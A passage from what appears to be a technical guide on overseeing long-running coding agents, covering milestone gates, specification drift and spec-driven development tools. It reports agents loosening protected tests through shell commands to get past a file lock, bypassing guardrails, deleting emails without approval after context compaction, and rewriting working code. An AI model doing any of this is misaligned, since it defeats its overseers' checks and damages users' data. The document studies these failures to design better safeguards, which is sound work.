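The shop has the same problem with its fourth import criterion, which requires every spreadsheet to keep its digest. Comparing digests works better than comparing modification times, because a synchronisation program can change the time without changing the contents. But the shop keeps selling during the run, and every order changes the digest of this year's spreadsheet, so a harness that enforced the criterion would halt the run each time. The owner means that no existing row may change. A program can test this against a copy made at the start, but it would miss a false order that the agent had added at the bottom.

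Limits on what an agent may touch can also be too rigid. In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), two agents each added a feature to the same program, after a planning model had declared which parts of which files they would need. In one version, the software halted any agent that tried to write elsewhere, which ended 46 of 90 runs. In 45 of those, the agent was editing a file on its list, but outside the declared part. Both features worked in 22.2% of the 90 runs, about the same as with no control (23.3%). Making the agents take turns raised the figure to 50.0%.

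Stricter policies affect ordinary work too. In *Permission Denied* (2026), agents under a strict security policy had at least one action blocked in 675 of 2,051 trials. Five tasks accounted for half of the blocks, so a developer could find many of the unsuitable rules by checking a few tasks.

Software controls can also fail to block some actions. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a control that protected a locked file from the agent's editing tool but not from shell commands. One agent with three failing tests used shell commands to loosen the tests, which were unprotected. The control made no measurable difference in the experiment because no agent tried to do what it was meant to prevent. Dhruv and colleagues also cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that bypassed well-enforced guardrails to complete their work.

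A check is also weaker when it relies on the agent for its facts. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes when the guard used the version number supplied by the model, and none did when it used the number recorded by the software. The models tested were small, but a harness can avoid the problem by recording such values itself.

The shop has the strongest reason to enforce a gate when a program can test the condition and a mistake would be hard to undo. The harness should keep the criteria where the agent can't edit them and block the switch until the order numbers match. A person needs to judge questions such as whether the search page is pleasant to use, and a hard stop based on a model's opinion would mostly add delays.

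### Approving a change during a run

Owners change their minds, and their requests count as violations if a gate has no way to accept changes. Abdo and Brom's workflow had no rule for accepting a change in the middle of a round. Some orchestrators improvised one by adding numbered amendments to the task list for the authors to approve, but direct requests bypassed this process. Abdo and Brom suggest making amendments a regular part of the workflow, so that the check accepts approved changes. They haven't tested this.

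In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), an agent's declaration lists the changes it will make separately from those it might need. When the agent first attempts a change from the second list, the software checks it against other agents' work and grants permission only if there is no conflict. In the later experiment, the software granted 38 such requests and formally rejected none. The halted runs involved changes on neither list, which the agent had no way to request. Nikolaev therefore wants a procedure that lets agents amend the declaration but still blocks unauthorized changes.

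*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Gemini CLI and Codex among the tools that can already ask the user to extend the agent's permissions in a specific way. A narrow question, such as "May I add a column for gift cards to the order table?", is safer than a general one. It leaves less room for misunderstanding than the exchange about the book figures, in which the agent treated an unclear answer as permission.

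The harness then has to record the answer in a place the agent can't edit, as the particle physics project does with its approvals file. If the shop's owner agrees to the gift card column, the harness can add it to the criteria with the date and the owner's exact words, rerun any affected checks, and let the run continue. At later gates, this record helps the checker distinguish an approved change from drift.

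## Re-reading the original specification to catch drift

The shop's agent can pass all four gates and still disobey the owner. Suppose the import passes, and the digests show that the old spreadsheets are unchanged. While building the search page, the agent notices that a search for "Meyer" misses some orders because somebody typed a space before the name. It removes the extra spaces from the spreadsheets and reruns the import. The search page now finds every order and passes. The tax report passes because the amounts haven't changed, and the switch passes because every order number is in the database. The change to the old spreadsheets goes undetected because only the import gate compared their digests, and that gate came before the edit.

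Each of these steps helped with the current milestone. To notice the problem, a checker has to reread the owner's original specification and compare all of it with the work, including the sentences unrelated to the search page.

Work can also pass its acceptance criteria because the criteria repeat a misreading of the specification. Suppose the owner asked for "a monthly tax report". A planning agent might take this to mean one report for each past month and write criteria that compare those reports with the old tax returns. The reports could all match even though the system can't produce next month's. More tests on past months wouldn't reveal this, but someone who reread the request might ask whether the system can handle future months.

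### How an agent loses a requirement

Summaries are more likely to omit limits than goals. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but not act until the user told it to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

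That agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, but leading models also lose constraints during compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and agents, summaries were about six times as likely to drop an instruction about how to work or what to leave alone as to drop a description of what to build.

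Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can recover from its files. These show what it is building and how far it has got, but the rules exist only in its context. In the shop, any new session can tell the goal from a half-finished search page, but nothing in the folder shows that the owner wanted the spreadsheets left alone.

The agent's results may not show that rules were lost. When the researchers forced two models with million-token windows to compact earlier, and therefore more often, the models' task scores barely changed. An owner who judges the run by its progress would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Later summaries don't restore the rules, because each works from the previous one and, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, can only discard more.

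An agent can also drift from a requirement that it still has access to. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal. In one example, a search agent found the actress it needed with its first query, then ran three more queries about the same film. Verifying agents can drift in the same way. One kept rejecting answers that were good enough, apparently because it prioritized certainty over finishing the task.

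Interruptions can also make an agent lose track of its task. In a case from *AndroidReality* (2026), an agent using a small model had to turn a phone's screen brightness up to the maximum. A message notification appeared, and the agent dismissed it, ended up on the home screen and reported success without changing the brightness. With an added component that compared the screen with the original task, the agent detected that it was off track, went back and moved the slider.

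*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) separates two failures that both look like drift. In *commitment drift*, the intention is absent from the agent's later contexts, as when the agent has lost the sentence about the old files. In *binding drift*, the intention is still there, but the agent no longer connects it to the thing it concerns, as when it remembers the sentence but mistakes the 2019 spreadsheet for a working copy. Reloading the sentence helps with commitment drift, but an agent with binding drift also needs a list of the exact files.

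Arjmandi tested the distinction with an agent that played interactive puzzle games. Ordinary code stored the agent's plan and supplied the next step. Removing this store raised the measured rate of plan abandonment from 0 to 1, meaning that the agent departed at essentially every step from the plan it would otherwise have had. Turning off the repair for binding drift didn't change the drift scores, because other code already controlled which object each action reached. The evidence is thin, since the main comparison used one game and only two of the three runs without the store produced a usable score. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs.

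### Keeping the goal and keeping the rules

In 2025, Arike and colleagues provided early evidence of drift with a simulation in which several agents managing a stock portfolio drifted from their assigned goal under pressure. Shen and colleagues cite this work and *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban and colleagues, as evidence that systems lose their way over long interactions.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock experiment with newer models. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profit, while messages during the run pressed it to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift as:

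D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − B) / T

G is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B is the money in stocks that serve the opposite goal, and T is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Every model except GPT-4o-mini scored at or near zero for all 30 steps.

The result changed when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, even though it was still in the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better, but in long runs a session often continues work that has already drifted. For example, if the shop's progress file records that an earlier session "cleaned" two spreadsheets, the next session may well clean a third.

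*3D GameDev Arena* provides the most encouraging evidence that agents can stay on task during long runs. The typical build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model. Language-model reviewers judged about 8% of the agents' operations on whether each still served the task. For three combinations of model and harness, between 96% and 100% did, and the rate didn't fall towards the end of a run. Kimi K3's lowest rate, 84.5%, came in the first quarter of the largest tasks. Most of its violations broke instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when it should only have planned. Excluding these raised its overall rate from 96.1% to 99.3%.

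The agents worked from a written plan, kept a persistent record of progress and reviewed each finished task against the specification, so the result may be partly due to the kind of checking described here. The reviewers were also models. When a second reviewer judged the same operations by the main agent, the two agreed in 92.3% of cases, but both approved almost everything, so much of that agreement could be due to chance.

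Even a 99% rate would leave the shop with ten operations in a run of 1,000 that didn't serve the task, and one edit is enough to alter an old file. A random 8% sample would have a 92% chance of missing any particular edit.

Agents do much worse when they are scored on following every rule in a task than when each rule is scored separately. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 358 programming tasks with an average of about eight constraints each, such as changing only certain files or reproducing a bug before fixing it. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but passed every scored item in only 19.0% of the tasks.

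The second figure is strict. A missing line in the final report counts as much as a forbidden change to the code, and a task fails even if the agent rightly broke a less important constraint to keep a more important one. But it is closer to what the shop's owner needs, because keeping most of the rules doesn't help if the agent broke the one that protected the only copy of the records.

The failures seem to cluster within tasks. Tasks had an average of 9.6 scored items, and Opus 4.8 met 69.0% of the items. If every task had the same number of items and failures were independent, it would have met every item in about 3% of tasks (0.69^9.6). Differences in the number of items may explain part of the gap between this estimate and the actual rate, but a checker that finds one broken rule still has good reason to look for others.

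*ANCHOR* doesn't measure drift over time. It excludes very long changes and gives agents all the constraints in the first request. A model sorted the failures by apparent cause, attributing 38.2% to constraints the agent hadn't noticed and 21.9% to constraints it had given too little priority. These labels are guesses based on the judges' reasoning, but they suggest that an agent can overlook a rule from the start. The shop therefore shouldn't wait until the context has filled up to compare the work with the owner's request.

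### The comparison at each gate

The checker needs a copy of the request that no summary has altered. The procedure has six steps:

1. Before the run, the harness saves the owner's request word for word in a file that the agent can read but not edit. Next to it, a numbered list separates the request into single requirements, with a reference to the sentence behind each.
2. At every gate, a checker with a fresh context loads the original request and any approved changes. It uses the executor's summary only to find its way around the files.
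3. The checker compares every requirement with the work as it now stands.
4. It compares every unfinished requirement with the remaining plan, to make sure that a later milestone will deal with it.
5. It records each requirement as met, open, broken or changed with approval, and saves the evidence.
6. If nothing is broken, the harness loads the original request and the approved changes into the executor's context and starts the next milestone. Otherwise, the stop rule applies.

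At the gate for the shop's search page, the record might look like this:

| Status | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The work satisfies the requirement now | Every order number is in the database |
| Open | The work is unfinished, and the remaining plan covers it | The agent hasn't built the tax report |
| Broken | The work violates the requirement, or nothing in the plan will satisfy it | The 2019 spreadsheet has a different digest |
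| Changed with approval | The owner has altered or withdrawn the requirement | Orders now include gift cards |

The checker has to go through the whole list of requirements at each gate, because later work can break one that was met at the previous gate. Programs can check the digests and order numbers, which leaves the model to judge requirements such as "a monthly tax report".

Comparing the request with the remaining plan catches unmet requirements that no remaining step will satisfy. If the request asks for monthly reports, but the plan only produces reports for past months and then makes the switch, the requirement doesn't count as open, because no step will produce next month's report. The checker can report this before the agent builds the wrong thing.

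Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper that draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. They propose putting the original specification back into the agent's context at intervals, keeping an explicit list of current goals, and watching for signs that the agent is moving away from them. A separate, slower process should revise the goal, asking a person if necessary. They argue that an agent that mixes the two processes becomes either too rigid or free to drift. They offer this as a design principle and don't test it. LongHorizon-Harness implements part of this by giving its manager the original request in every round.

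Experiments support some of the steps. In Wang and colleagues' compaction study, summaries retained on average only 17% of the limits the researchers had planted. When a separate program collected the limits and added them to each summary, more than 90% survived, and the model chose the action that respected them on 93.4% to 96.3% of test questions.

Having the rule in context wasn't always enough, though. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. A harness that only reloads the owner's request would probably prevent some edits to the spreadsheets but not others, so the checker still has to compare the files.

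Having the harness load the request is also better than leaving the agent to look it up. Salle and colleagues tried saving the complete history to disk before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it, but task scores didn't improve on any of the three benchmarks. The researchers didn't measure whether the saved history helped agents keep the rules, but an agent that has forgotten a rule has little reason to look for it.

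### When the owner changes the task

Once the owner has changed the original request, the checker should compare the work with the original text plus the approved changes, applied in the order the owner made them. The file keeps the original wording, along with a dated record of each change and the requirement it affects.

Suppose the agent had asked before removing the spaces, and the owner had answered, "Yes, but only in the 2024 file." The checker could then mark the requirement about old files as changed with approval for that one file and record a new digest after the edit. If the agent had also tidied the 2019 file, the requirement would still be broken for that file. If the entry didn't quote the owner's exact words, a later checker might read it as permission to tidy every file.

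The agent's first plan is a poor standard for the same reason. Reviewers in *3D GameDev Arena* checked the work against the goal, which they updated whenever somebody approved a change, and against the plan the agent had made before coding, which they didn't update. In the last quarter of the run on the largest tasks, only 91.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled operations followed its first plan, though all the sampled operations served the goal. Most of the departures were for work approved after the agent wrote its plan, so a gate that enforced the plan would have blocked approved work.

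The harness should notify the agent when the specification changes as well as record the change, because the agent may not notice an edit to the file. In one test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run without sending the agent a message about it. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

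A change can also affect finished work. In another test, the agents knew in advance that their goal would switch from reducing emissions to making a profit. When some of them took over a run after the switch, they invested new money according to the new goal but didn't sell the stocks left over from the old one. Similarly, the shop's agent might add a gift card column for new orders but leave it empty for the thousands it had already imported. The checks that run again after an approved change should therefore include those for milestones that passed weeks ago.

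### How often to compare

A single comparison can miss a lot. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) reports a change to a program of 717,725 lines. Users worked with an AI model in a panel that had to stay open until the model finished its answer. The agent had to let them close the panel and return later to the same answer in progress. Much of the program assumed the panel would stay open, and no existing test described the new behaviour.

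The agent first wrote a specification and compared it with the existing code in 14 passes, each in a new session. It made about 85 corrections, and the number of files in the plan grew from 110 to 160. (The figure of 85 is partly an estimate, because the records of five passes were lost.) Abenhaïm then froze the specification. The agent wrote the code, repaired the errors found by the compiler and unit tests, and compared the code with the frozen text until two passes in a row found nothing. This took 17 passes, with these numbers of corrections:

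10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0

The code needed 116 corrections, bringing the total to 201 over the 31 passes. The fifth pass found only two faults, and a developer might reasonably have stopped there, but later passes found another 62, some of which the corrections themselves may have introduced.

Abenhaïm found no bugs when he first ran the program or in about thirty sessions afterwards. The change took three days, affected 189 files and cost $2,430 in model use. But this is one case with no comparison, and Abenhaïm's company makes the agent. Nobody independently confirmed that the 201 findings were real faults, and some were ambiguities that might never have caused trouble. The case shows that repeated comparison with a fixed text can keep turning up differences for a long time, but not how many of those differences mattered.

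Checking more often can also do harm. Shen and colleagues built a *steering agent* that watches another agent work and can intervene between gates. At each step, it makes a quick yes-or-no prediction of whether the run needs help. If "yes" is likely enough, it reasons at greater length and writes guidance. The researchers trained it by restarting runs from the same point with and without its guidance and comparing the outcomes.

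On seven sets of search questions, the trained steering agent raised the average score from 42.70 to 49.36, with about one intervention per question. The same model without this training raised it by only 1.84 points. In a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff lowered the score by 7.14 points and increased the average number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. With training, it raised the score by 5.34 points.

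The steering agent and the agent it supervised used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions were much shorter than the shop's job, so the figures may not apply to it. But they show that a supervisor can make things worse when it has to find something to say at every step. A checker at a gate should be able to report that all the requirements are fine and let the work continue.

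### What re-reading cannot repair

Re-reading the specification doesn't make an ambiguous requirement clearer. In the stock simulation, some apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. Agents described the right goal but held on to unsuitable stocks because the prompt didn't specify that the budget included stocks they already owned. Once this was added, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently, though most other models improved only slightly or not at all. If the shop's planner and checker both take "monthly tax report" to mean reports on past months, the checker will mark the requirement as met. The checker could instead look for requirements with more than one reasonable interpretation and ask the owner to choose, but this works only if the model notices the second interpretation.

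A specification can also be clear but wrong. Suppose the owner writes that each spreadsheet covers one calendar year, but the 2021 file also contains orders from the following January. An agent that follows the specification will assign those orders to the wrong year. Abenhaïm's first 14 passes were meant to catch this kind of mistake by comparing the specification with the existing system before freezing it. The shop could check the owner's description against the files in the same way, though that wouldn't reveal that the owner had asked for the wrong kind of report.

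Outdated text may be the most dangerous, because agents tend to follow it even when they can see it no longer fits. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose instruction files specified one convention while all the existing code used another. They had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

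Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive the two sources. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less authority so that hidden text in a file or web page can't redirect them. One sentence added to the user's instructions gave existing code precedence over documentation and asked the agent to report any conflict. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

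The shop shouldn't copy that sentence into its specification. In every project that Xu and Wu tested, the file was out of date and the code was right. At a gate, however, the checker has to judge the work, and a rule that gave the work precedence over the specification would excuse the altered spreadsheets.

Xu and Wu's distinction between rules and descriptions is more useful here. "Leave the old files untouched" is a rule, and it holds until the owner changes it, whatever the files look like. "Every spreadsheet puts the month first" is a description, which the checker can test by opening the 2019 file. If the file doesn't match the description, the checker should report the conflict and ask the owner to correct the specification before the agent imports anything.

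## Spec-driven development as prescribed and as practised

In *spec-driven development*, an agent writes a specification, a plan and a task list before writing code, then works from them. The practice barely existed before 2025. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) counted 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Developers added 92% of these files in 2026.

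Böckeler distinguishes three versions of the practice. In *spec-first* development, the specification guides one task, and the team may throw it away afterwards. In *spec-anchored* development, the team keeps it and updates it whenever the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* development, people edit only the specification, and an agent regenerates the code from it. Spec-first would be enough for the shop's move to a database. If the owner also wants agents to maintain the new system for years, somebody has to keep the specification correct throughout that time.

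### What Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec prescribe

GitHub's Spec Kit divides the work into four steps: specify, plan, tasks and implement. The project also has a *constitution*, a file that applies to every change. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes it as the place for project-wide principles, constraints and non-negotiable requirements, so the shop's rule about the old files would belong there.

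GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) sets out four steps. The user describes what to build and why, and the agent writes a specification (spec.md). The user then gives a technical direction, and the agent writes a plan (plan.md). The agent breaks both documents into a list of tasks (tasks.md) and then implements them. According to Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit*, the specification in the July 2026 version contains independently testable user stories, edge cases, numbered requirements and measurable outcomes.

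The user starts each step and can read the latest file before going on, but doesn't have to approve it. The steps for clarifying the specification and analysing the documents are optional. The files contain checklists that work like a definition of done, but Böckeler points out that an AI interprets them, so it may not follow them. Teams that want stricter gates can add them through extensions, of which GitHub lists 91.

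Amazon's Kiro produces three files: requirements.md, design.md and tasks.md. The requirements file holds user stories and acceptance criteria in the EARS format. For a bug, bugfix.md replaces it and records the current behaviour, the expected behaviour and the behaviour that must not change. Sharma's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* describes the standard workflow, in which the user approves each document before work begins on the next.

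Kiro also offers *Quick Spec*, in which the agent asks some questions and then writes all three files without stopping for these approvals. Kiro recommends the standard workflow for unfamiliar, high-stakes or compliance-sensitive work, which would include work on the shop's tax records.

Sharma explains that Kiro has an optional analysis that generates several interpretations of each requirement. If the interpretations differ, Kiro prompts the user to choose between two meanings, which might catch the ambiguity in the shop's "monthly tax report". The analysis also uses automated logic to look for requirements that no program could satisfy together.

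OpenSpec, from Fission AI, separates the current state of a system from the history of its changes. Each *capability*, such as searching for orders, has a lasting spec.md file that describes how the system behaves now. Each change has its own folder with a proposal, a design, a task list and the proposed edits to the lasting specs. When the work is finished, the tool merges those edits into the lasting specs and moves the folder to an archive, according to OpenSpec's documentation.

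OpenSpec describes its steps as "actions, not phases", which users can take in any order, and it requires no approval. It has a command that checks the finished work against the change, but users must enable an expanded set of commands to get it, according to OpenSpec's *The workflow*.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a person approves | Nowhere by rule, but the user starts each step | Between phases, except in Quick Spec | Nowhere by rule |
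| How the finished work is checked | On request | Optional tests based on the requirements | On request |
| What happens to the spec afterwards | The team decides | The team updates one spec per feature | The tool merges the edits and archives the change |

Kiro requires all its approvals before the agent writes any code. The user can then click "Run all Tasks". Kiro works out which tasks depend on each other and runs independent ones at the same time, in groups that Kiro's *Specs* calls waves. If one task fails, the others in progress keep running. A crashed import should therefore hold up the search page, which depends on it, but not unrelated work. An import that silently skipped orders would not delay any other task, because it would look complete. The row-count check from the shop's import gate would run only if somebody had included it in the tasks or tests.

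Conductor, a tool for Google's Gemini CLI, comes closer to milestone gates. Agarwal and colleagues found that it prescribes approval of the spec, the plan and each phase of the work, with a manual check at the end of every phase.

### Interviews, Reddit posts and 266 repositories

Agarwal and colleagues compared what the tools prescribe with what developers do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released their own tools, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 repositories from their corpus with at least ten stars and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) that touched a spec. The commit requirement alone reduced the sample from 1,031 repositories, so the results describe projects that kept up the practice. OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of the files, so its users strongly influence the figures.

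The makers of OpenSpec and Spec Kit tell users to keep implementation detail out of the specification. When a language model judged 1,000 documents from the sample, it found such detail in an estimated 77.6% of specs, and in 58.2% the detail filled a section or more. Three quarters of the specs with implementation detail named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions.

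Developers had reasons for this. One team described the method wherever it thought AI had "very low capability", and another included error codes so that the agent could connect to other systems. But such details make poor acceptance criteria, and the names go out of date when somebody reorganizes the code, even if the program's behavior stays the same.

Most developers used specifications selectively. An estimated 82.0% of the specifications described new features. Interviewees often skipped specifications for small tasks, bugs and urgent repairs. Eight decided whether to write one mainly by the task's size or complexity, and seven by its risk or uncertainty. Risk seems the better guide to where a gate belongs, because the shop's final switch could be a small task and still lose orders.

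Only seven interviewees read specifications in full, while another seven read them partially and five left the review mainly to agents. Those who read them in full typically worked in organizations where several people reviewed specifications together.

The repositories contain little evidence of review by a second person. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 inline comments on specs. People started only 112 comment threads, in 31 repositories. These figures don't measure how carefully people read the specs, because a reviewer may leave no comment or discuss them elsewhere.

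Agarwal and colleagues found a single recorded commit for 81.5% of spec files, but this doesn't necessarily mean that developers neglect specs after writing them. Many of these files are OpenSpec's archived changes, which nobody has a reason to edit. Among archived changes, 95.4% had one commit, compared with 47.4% of OpenSpec's lasting specs. The count also misses any commits made before a file moved, and OpenSpec moves every change it archives. Even a lasting spec with one commit may be correct if the feature hasn't changed.

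Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specs made agents' work more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. Most interviewees also reported that code and specs diverged. One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven runs took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens. The team said it couldn't prove that the code was better.

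Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come partly from making developers work out what they want. In that case, any planning before the agent starts might help as much. They propose testing this by comparing agents that receive a spec with agents whose developers wrote one but withheld it. A few organizations also found that specs helped product managers and developers understand each other, while developers working alone saw no such benefit.

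### When one agent writes the criteria, the code and the tests

Ten interviewees approved a specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision. These interviewees relied on tests, automatic checks and reviewing agents. Seven others approved each phase, although some only skimmed the documents first. Nearly all interviewees verified code mainly through agent-written tests. The specification is therefore often the last thing a person approves before the finished product, and that person may not have read all of it.

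In the shop, the agent might look at a recent spreadsheet and write in the specification that all dates put the month first. It then writes a criterion that an order dated 04/07 must appear under 7 April, an import program that does this, and a test that confirms it. The criterion, the code and the test agree because all three contain the same mistake. An owner who skims the document sees a reasonable sentence about date formats and approves it.

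An owner can read only part of a specification if it is the right part. Agarwal and colleagues note that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what the user wants, while much of the rest is context for the agent. They recommend that a person write or approve the criteria even when agents produce everything else. They also want tools to put this material first, highlight later changes to the criteria, and use separate contexts for specification, implementation and review.

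The interviews give this advice some support. Of the eleven interviewees who set or checked acceptance criteria, defined tests or reviewed the agent's tests, two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The groups are small, and nobody counted the defects in their software, so this doesn't show that the practice prevented faults.

### Do better specifications go with better code?

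Claudino and colleagues examined whether projects with better specifications also had better code. They rated the specifications, plans and tasks of the 114 projects in their study from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, such as completeness, consistency and verifiability, giving each project a total score out of 30. They then analysed the code of 100 projects with SonarQube, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, and collected data on development activity from 109.

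| Median | Score of 18 or less | Score of 19 to 22 | Score of 23 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

The top group did significantly better than the bottom group on vulnerabilities, complexity (the number of separate paths through the code) and bug-fix commits, but not on bugs. The middle group had the most vulnerabilities, though, so they didn't fall steadily as the specification score rose. Across all projects, the score's correlations with complexity and bug-fix commits were about −0.21. Squaring this suggests the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how projects ranked on each measure.

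The top group also had about four times as many contributors as the bottom group. A larger team may have more time to write specifications and to improve code, so the specifications may not have caused the difference. Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as hypotheses to test further.

SonarQube also can't check whether a program does what its owner wanted. An import program that skipped half of the 2019 orders could still be simple, secure and free of suspicious patterns. The share of bug-fix commits is closer to what a gate is meant to improve, but the researchers identified them by labels such as "fix:" at the start of the commit message, and teams may label their work differently.

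Each of the 40 recommended practices had the support of a majority of the 15 practitioners interviewed. The most interesting disagreements were about effort. Four practitioners disagreed with tracing every requirement to its implementation, and one of them doubted that anyone would read so much generated material. A program can do some of this work, and one practitioner already used an agent to look for requirements that the code didn't implement.

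### Böckeler's criticisms and the waterfall objection

When Böckeler tried three spec-driven tools in September 2025, they often produced documents out of proportion to the work. Kiro wrote 16 criteria for a small bug. For a medium-sized feature, Spec Kit produced many files that repeated each other and the existing code. She wrote that she would "rather review code than all these markdown files", and thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its output.

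The agents also didn't reliably follow the documents. In one case, Spec Kit's research step correctly described some existing classes, but the agent later mistook these notes for a specification of new classes and generated them all again. At other times, it followed a rule in the constitution too eagerly. Böckeler worried that so many files and checklists could give developers a false sense of control.

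Böckeler's criticisms come from her own trials as one experienced developer, and she never finished the feature she was building with Spec Kit. The tools have also changed since. But Agarwal and colleagues heard similar complaints in 2026 about long documents and agents that didn't follow them. Böckeler often writes a specification herself before giving work to an agent, so she wasn't rejecting specifications in general.

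A broader objection is that spec-driven development repeats the mistakes of *waterfall* development, in which a team completes the requirements, then the design, then the code. People often find out what they need only when they see a working product, and by then much of the work may rest on the wrong requirements. Böckeler is sceptical of extensive upfront design for this reason and thinks small, iterative steps give developers better control.

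Supporters reply that specifications now take much less effort to write. Agarwal and colleagues explain that an agent can draft one in minutes and work directly from ordinary language, so a team loses little by throwing away a bad draft. But people don't read any faster than before, so agents could easily produce more specifications than anyone can review.

Specifications can also be short. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, OpenSpec's open change specs had a median length of 334 words, compared with 877 for Kiro's requirements and 1,286 for Spec Kit's specifications. These counts exclude separate designs, plans and task lists. OpenSpec's maker argues in Y Combinator's *OpenSpec* that a specification is easier to read than a large set of code changes. This is probably true, but somebody still has to check that the code does what the specification describes.

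The most direct reply to the waterfall objection is that teams can revise the documents as they learn. OpenSpec's documentation gives the example of a developer who discovers during implementation that the design was wrong, updates the specs and continues. Sharma explains that when the design changes in Kiro's faster workflow, the tool regenerates only the design and the tasks.

However, an agent that can revise everything at any time can also weaken a criterion its work has failed, so the owner should still approve any change to the acceptance criteria. The detailed criteria for the search page can wait until work on it begins, so the waterfall objection applies mainly to the requirements the owner needs to settle in advance, such as keeping every order.

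### Spec decay

A specification that was correct at the final gate can become wrong later. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish this *spec decay* from drift during implementation. Suppose a specification requires a website to log users out after 30 minutes. If the agent implements 60 minutes instead, the work has drifted. If the owner later decides on 60 minutes and somebody changes only the code, the specification has decayed.

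In the shop, a developer might fix the tax report a month after the switch so that it leaves out cancelled orders, but not update the specification. A year later, the owner asks an agent to add a new tax rate. The agent reads in the old specification that the report should include every order, and restores the cancelled ones. This risk is realistic because the agents in Xu and Wu's experiment often followed outdated instructions over working code.

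Some developers avoid the problem by discarding specifications after the work is done, but then need another record of what they intended. Others keep the specification current or leave out details that change often. Several interviewees built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by agents. These were costly and not always reliable, and one tool maker's verification command worked only about half the time. A check can also show that the specification and the code disagree without showing which is wrong.

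Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, proposes blocking any change that lets the two diverge. Each part of a program has a file called SPEC.md, which separates its *contract*, meaning what other parts may rely on, from its internal design. The engine uses these files to work out how the parts should be connected, then analyses the code to find out how they really are. It blocks a change in four cases:

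- Some code belongs to no specification.
- One part uses another without declaring it.
- One part uses another's internal files instead of its contract.
- A part that others depend on has no contract.

This *drift gate* doesn't depend on an agent's cooperation. The version in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) runs at every attempted commit and also works on code written by people.

The gate's four rules cover only how the parts are connected, so drift is still possible, although Grabowski calls it a "structural impossibility". If somebody changed the logout time from 30 to 60 minutes, the connections would stay the same, so the rules would not block the change. The same applies to the shop's cancelled orders, because the corrected report would use the same database in the same way. The engine only warns about promised behaviour that has no test.

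The engine also determines which changes a person must approve. A change that breaks a contract or alters a basic rule needs approval first. A change that only adds to a contract can go ahead and be reviewed later, and internal changes need no review. In Grabowski's worked example, an agent adds discount codes to an online checkout. This counts as an addition, so it goes ahead and a person hears about it afterwards, even though it changes what customers pay. A shop would probably want a stricter rule for anything involving money.

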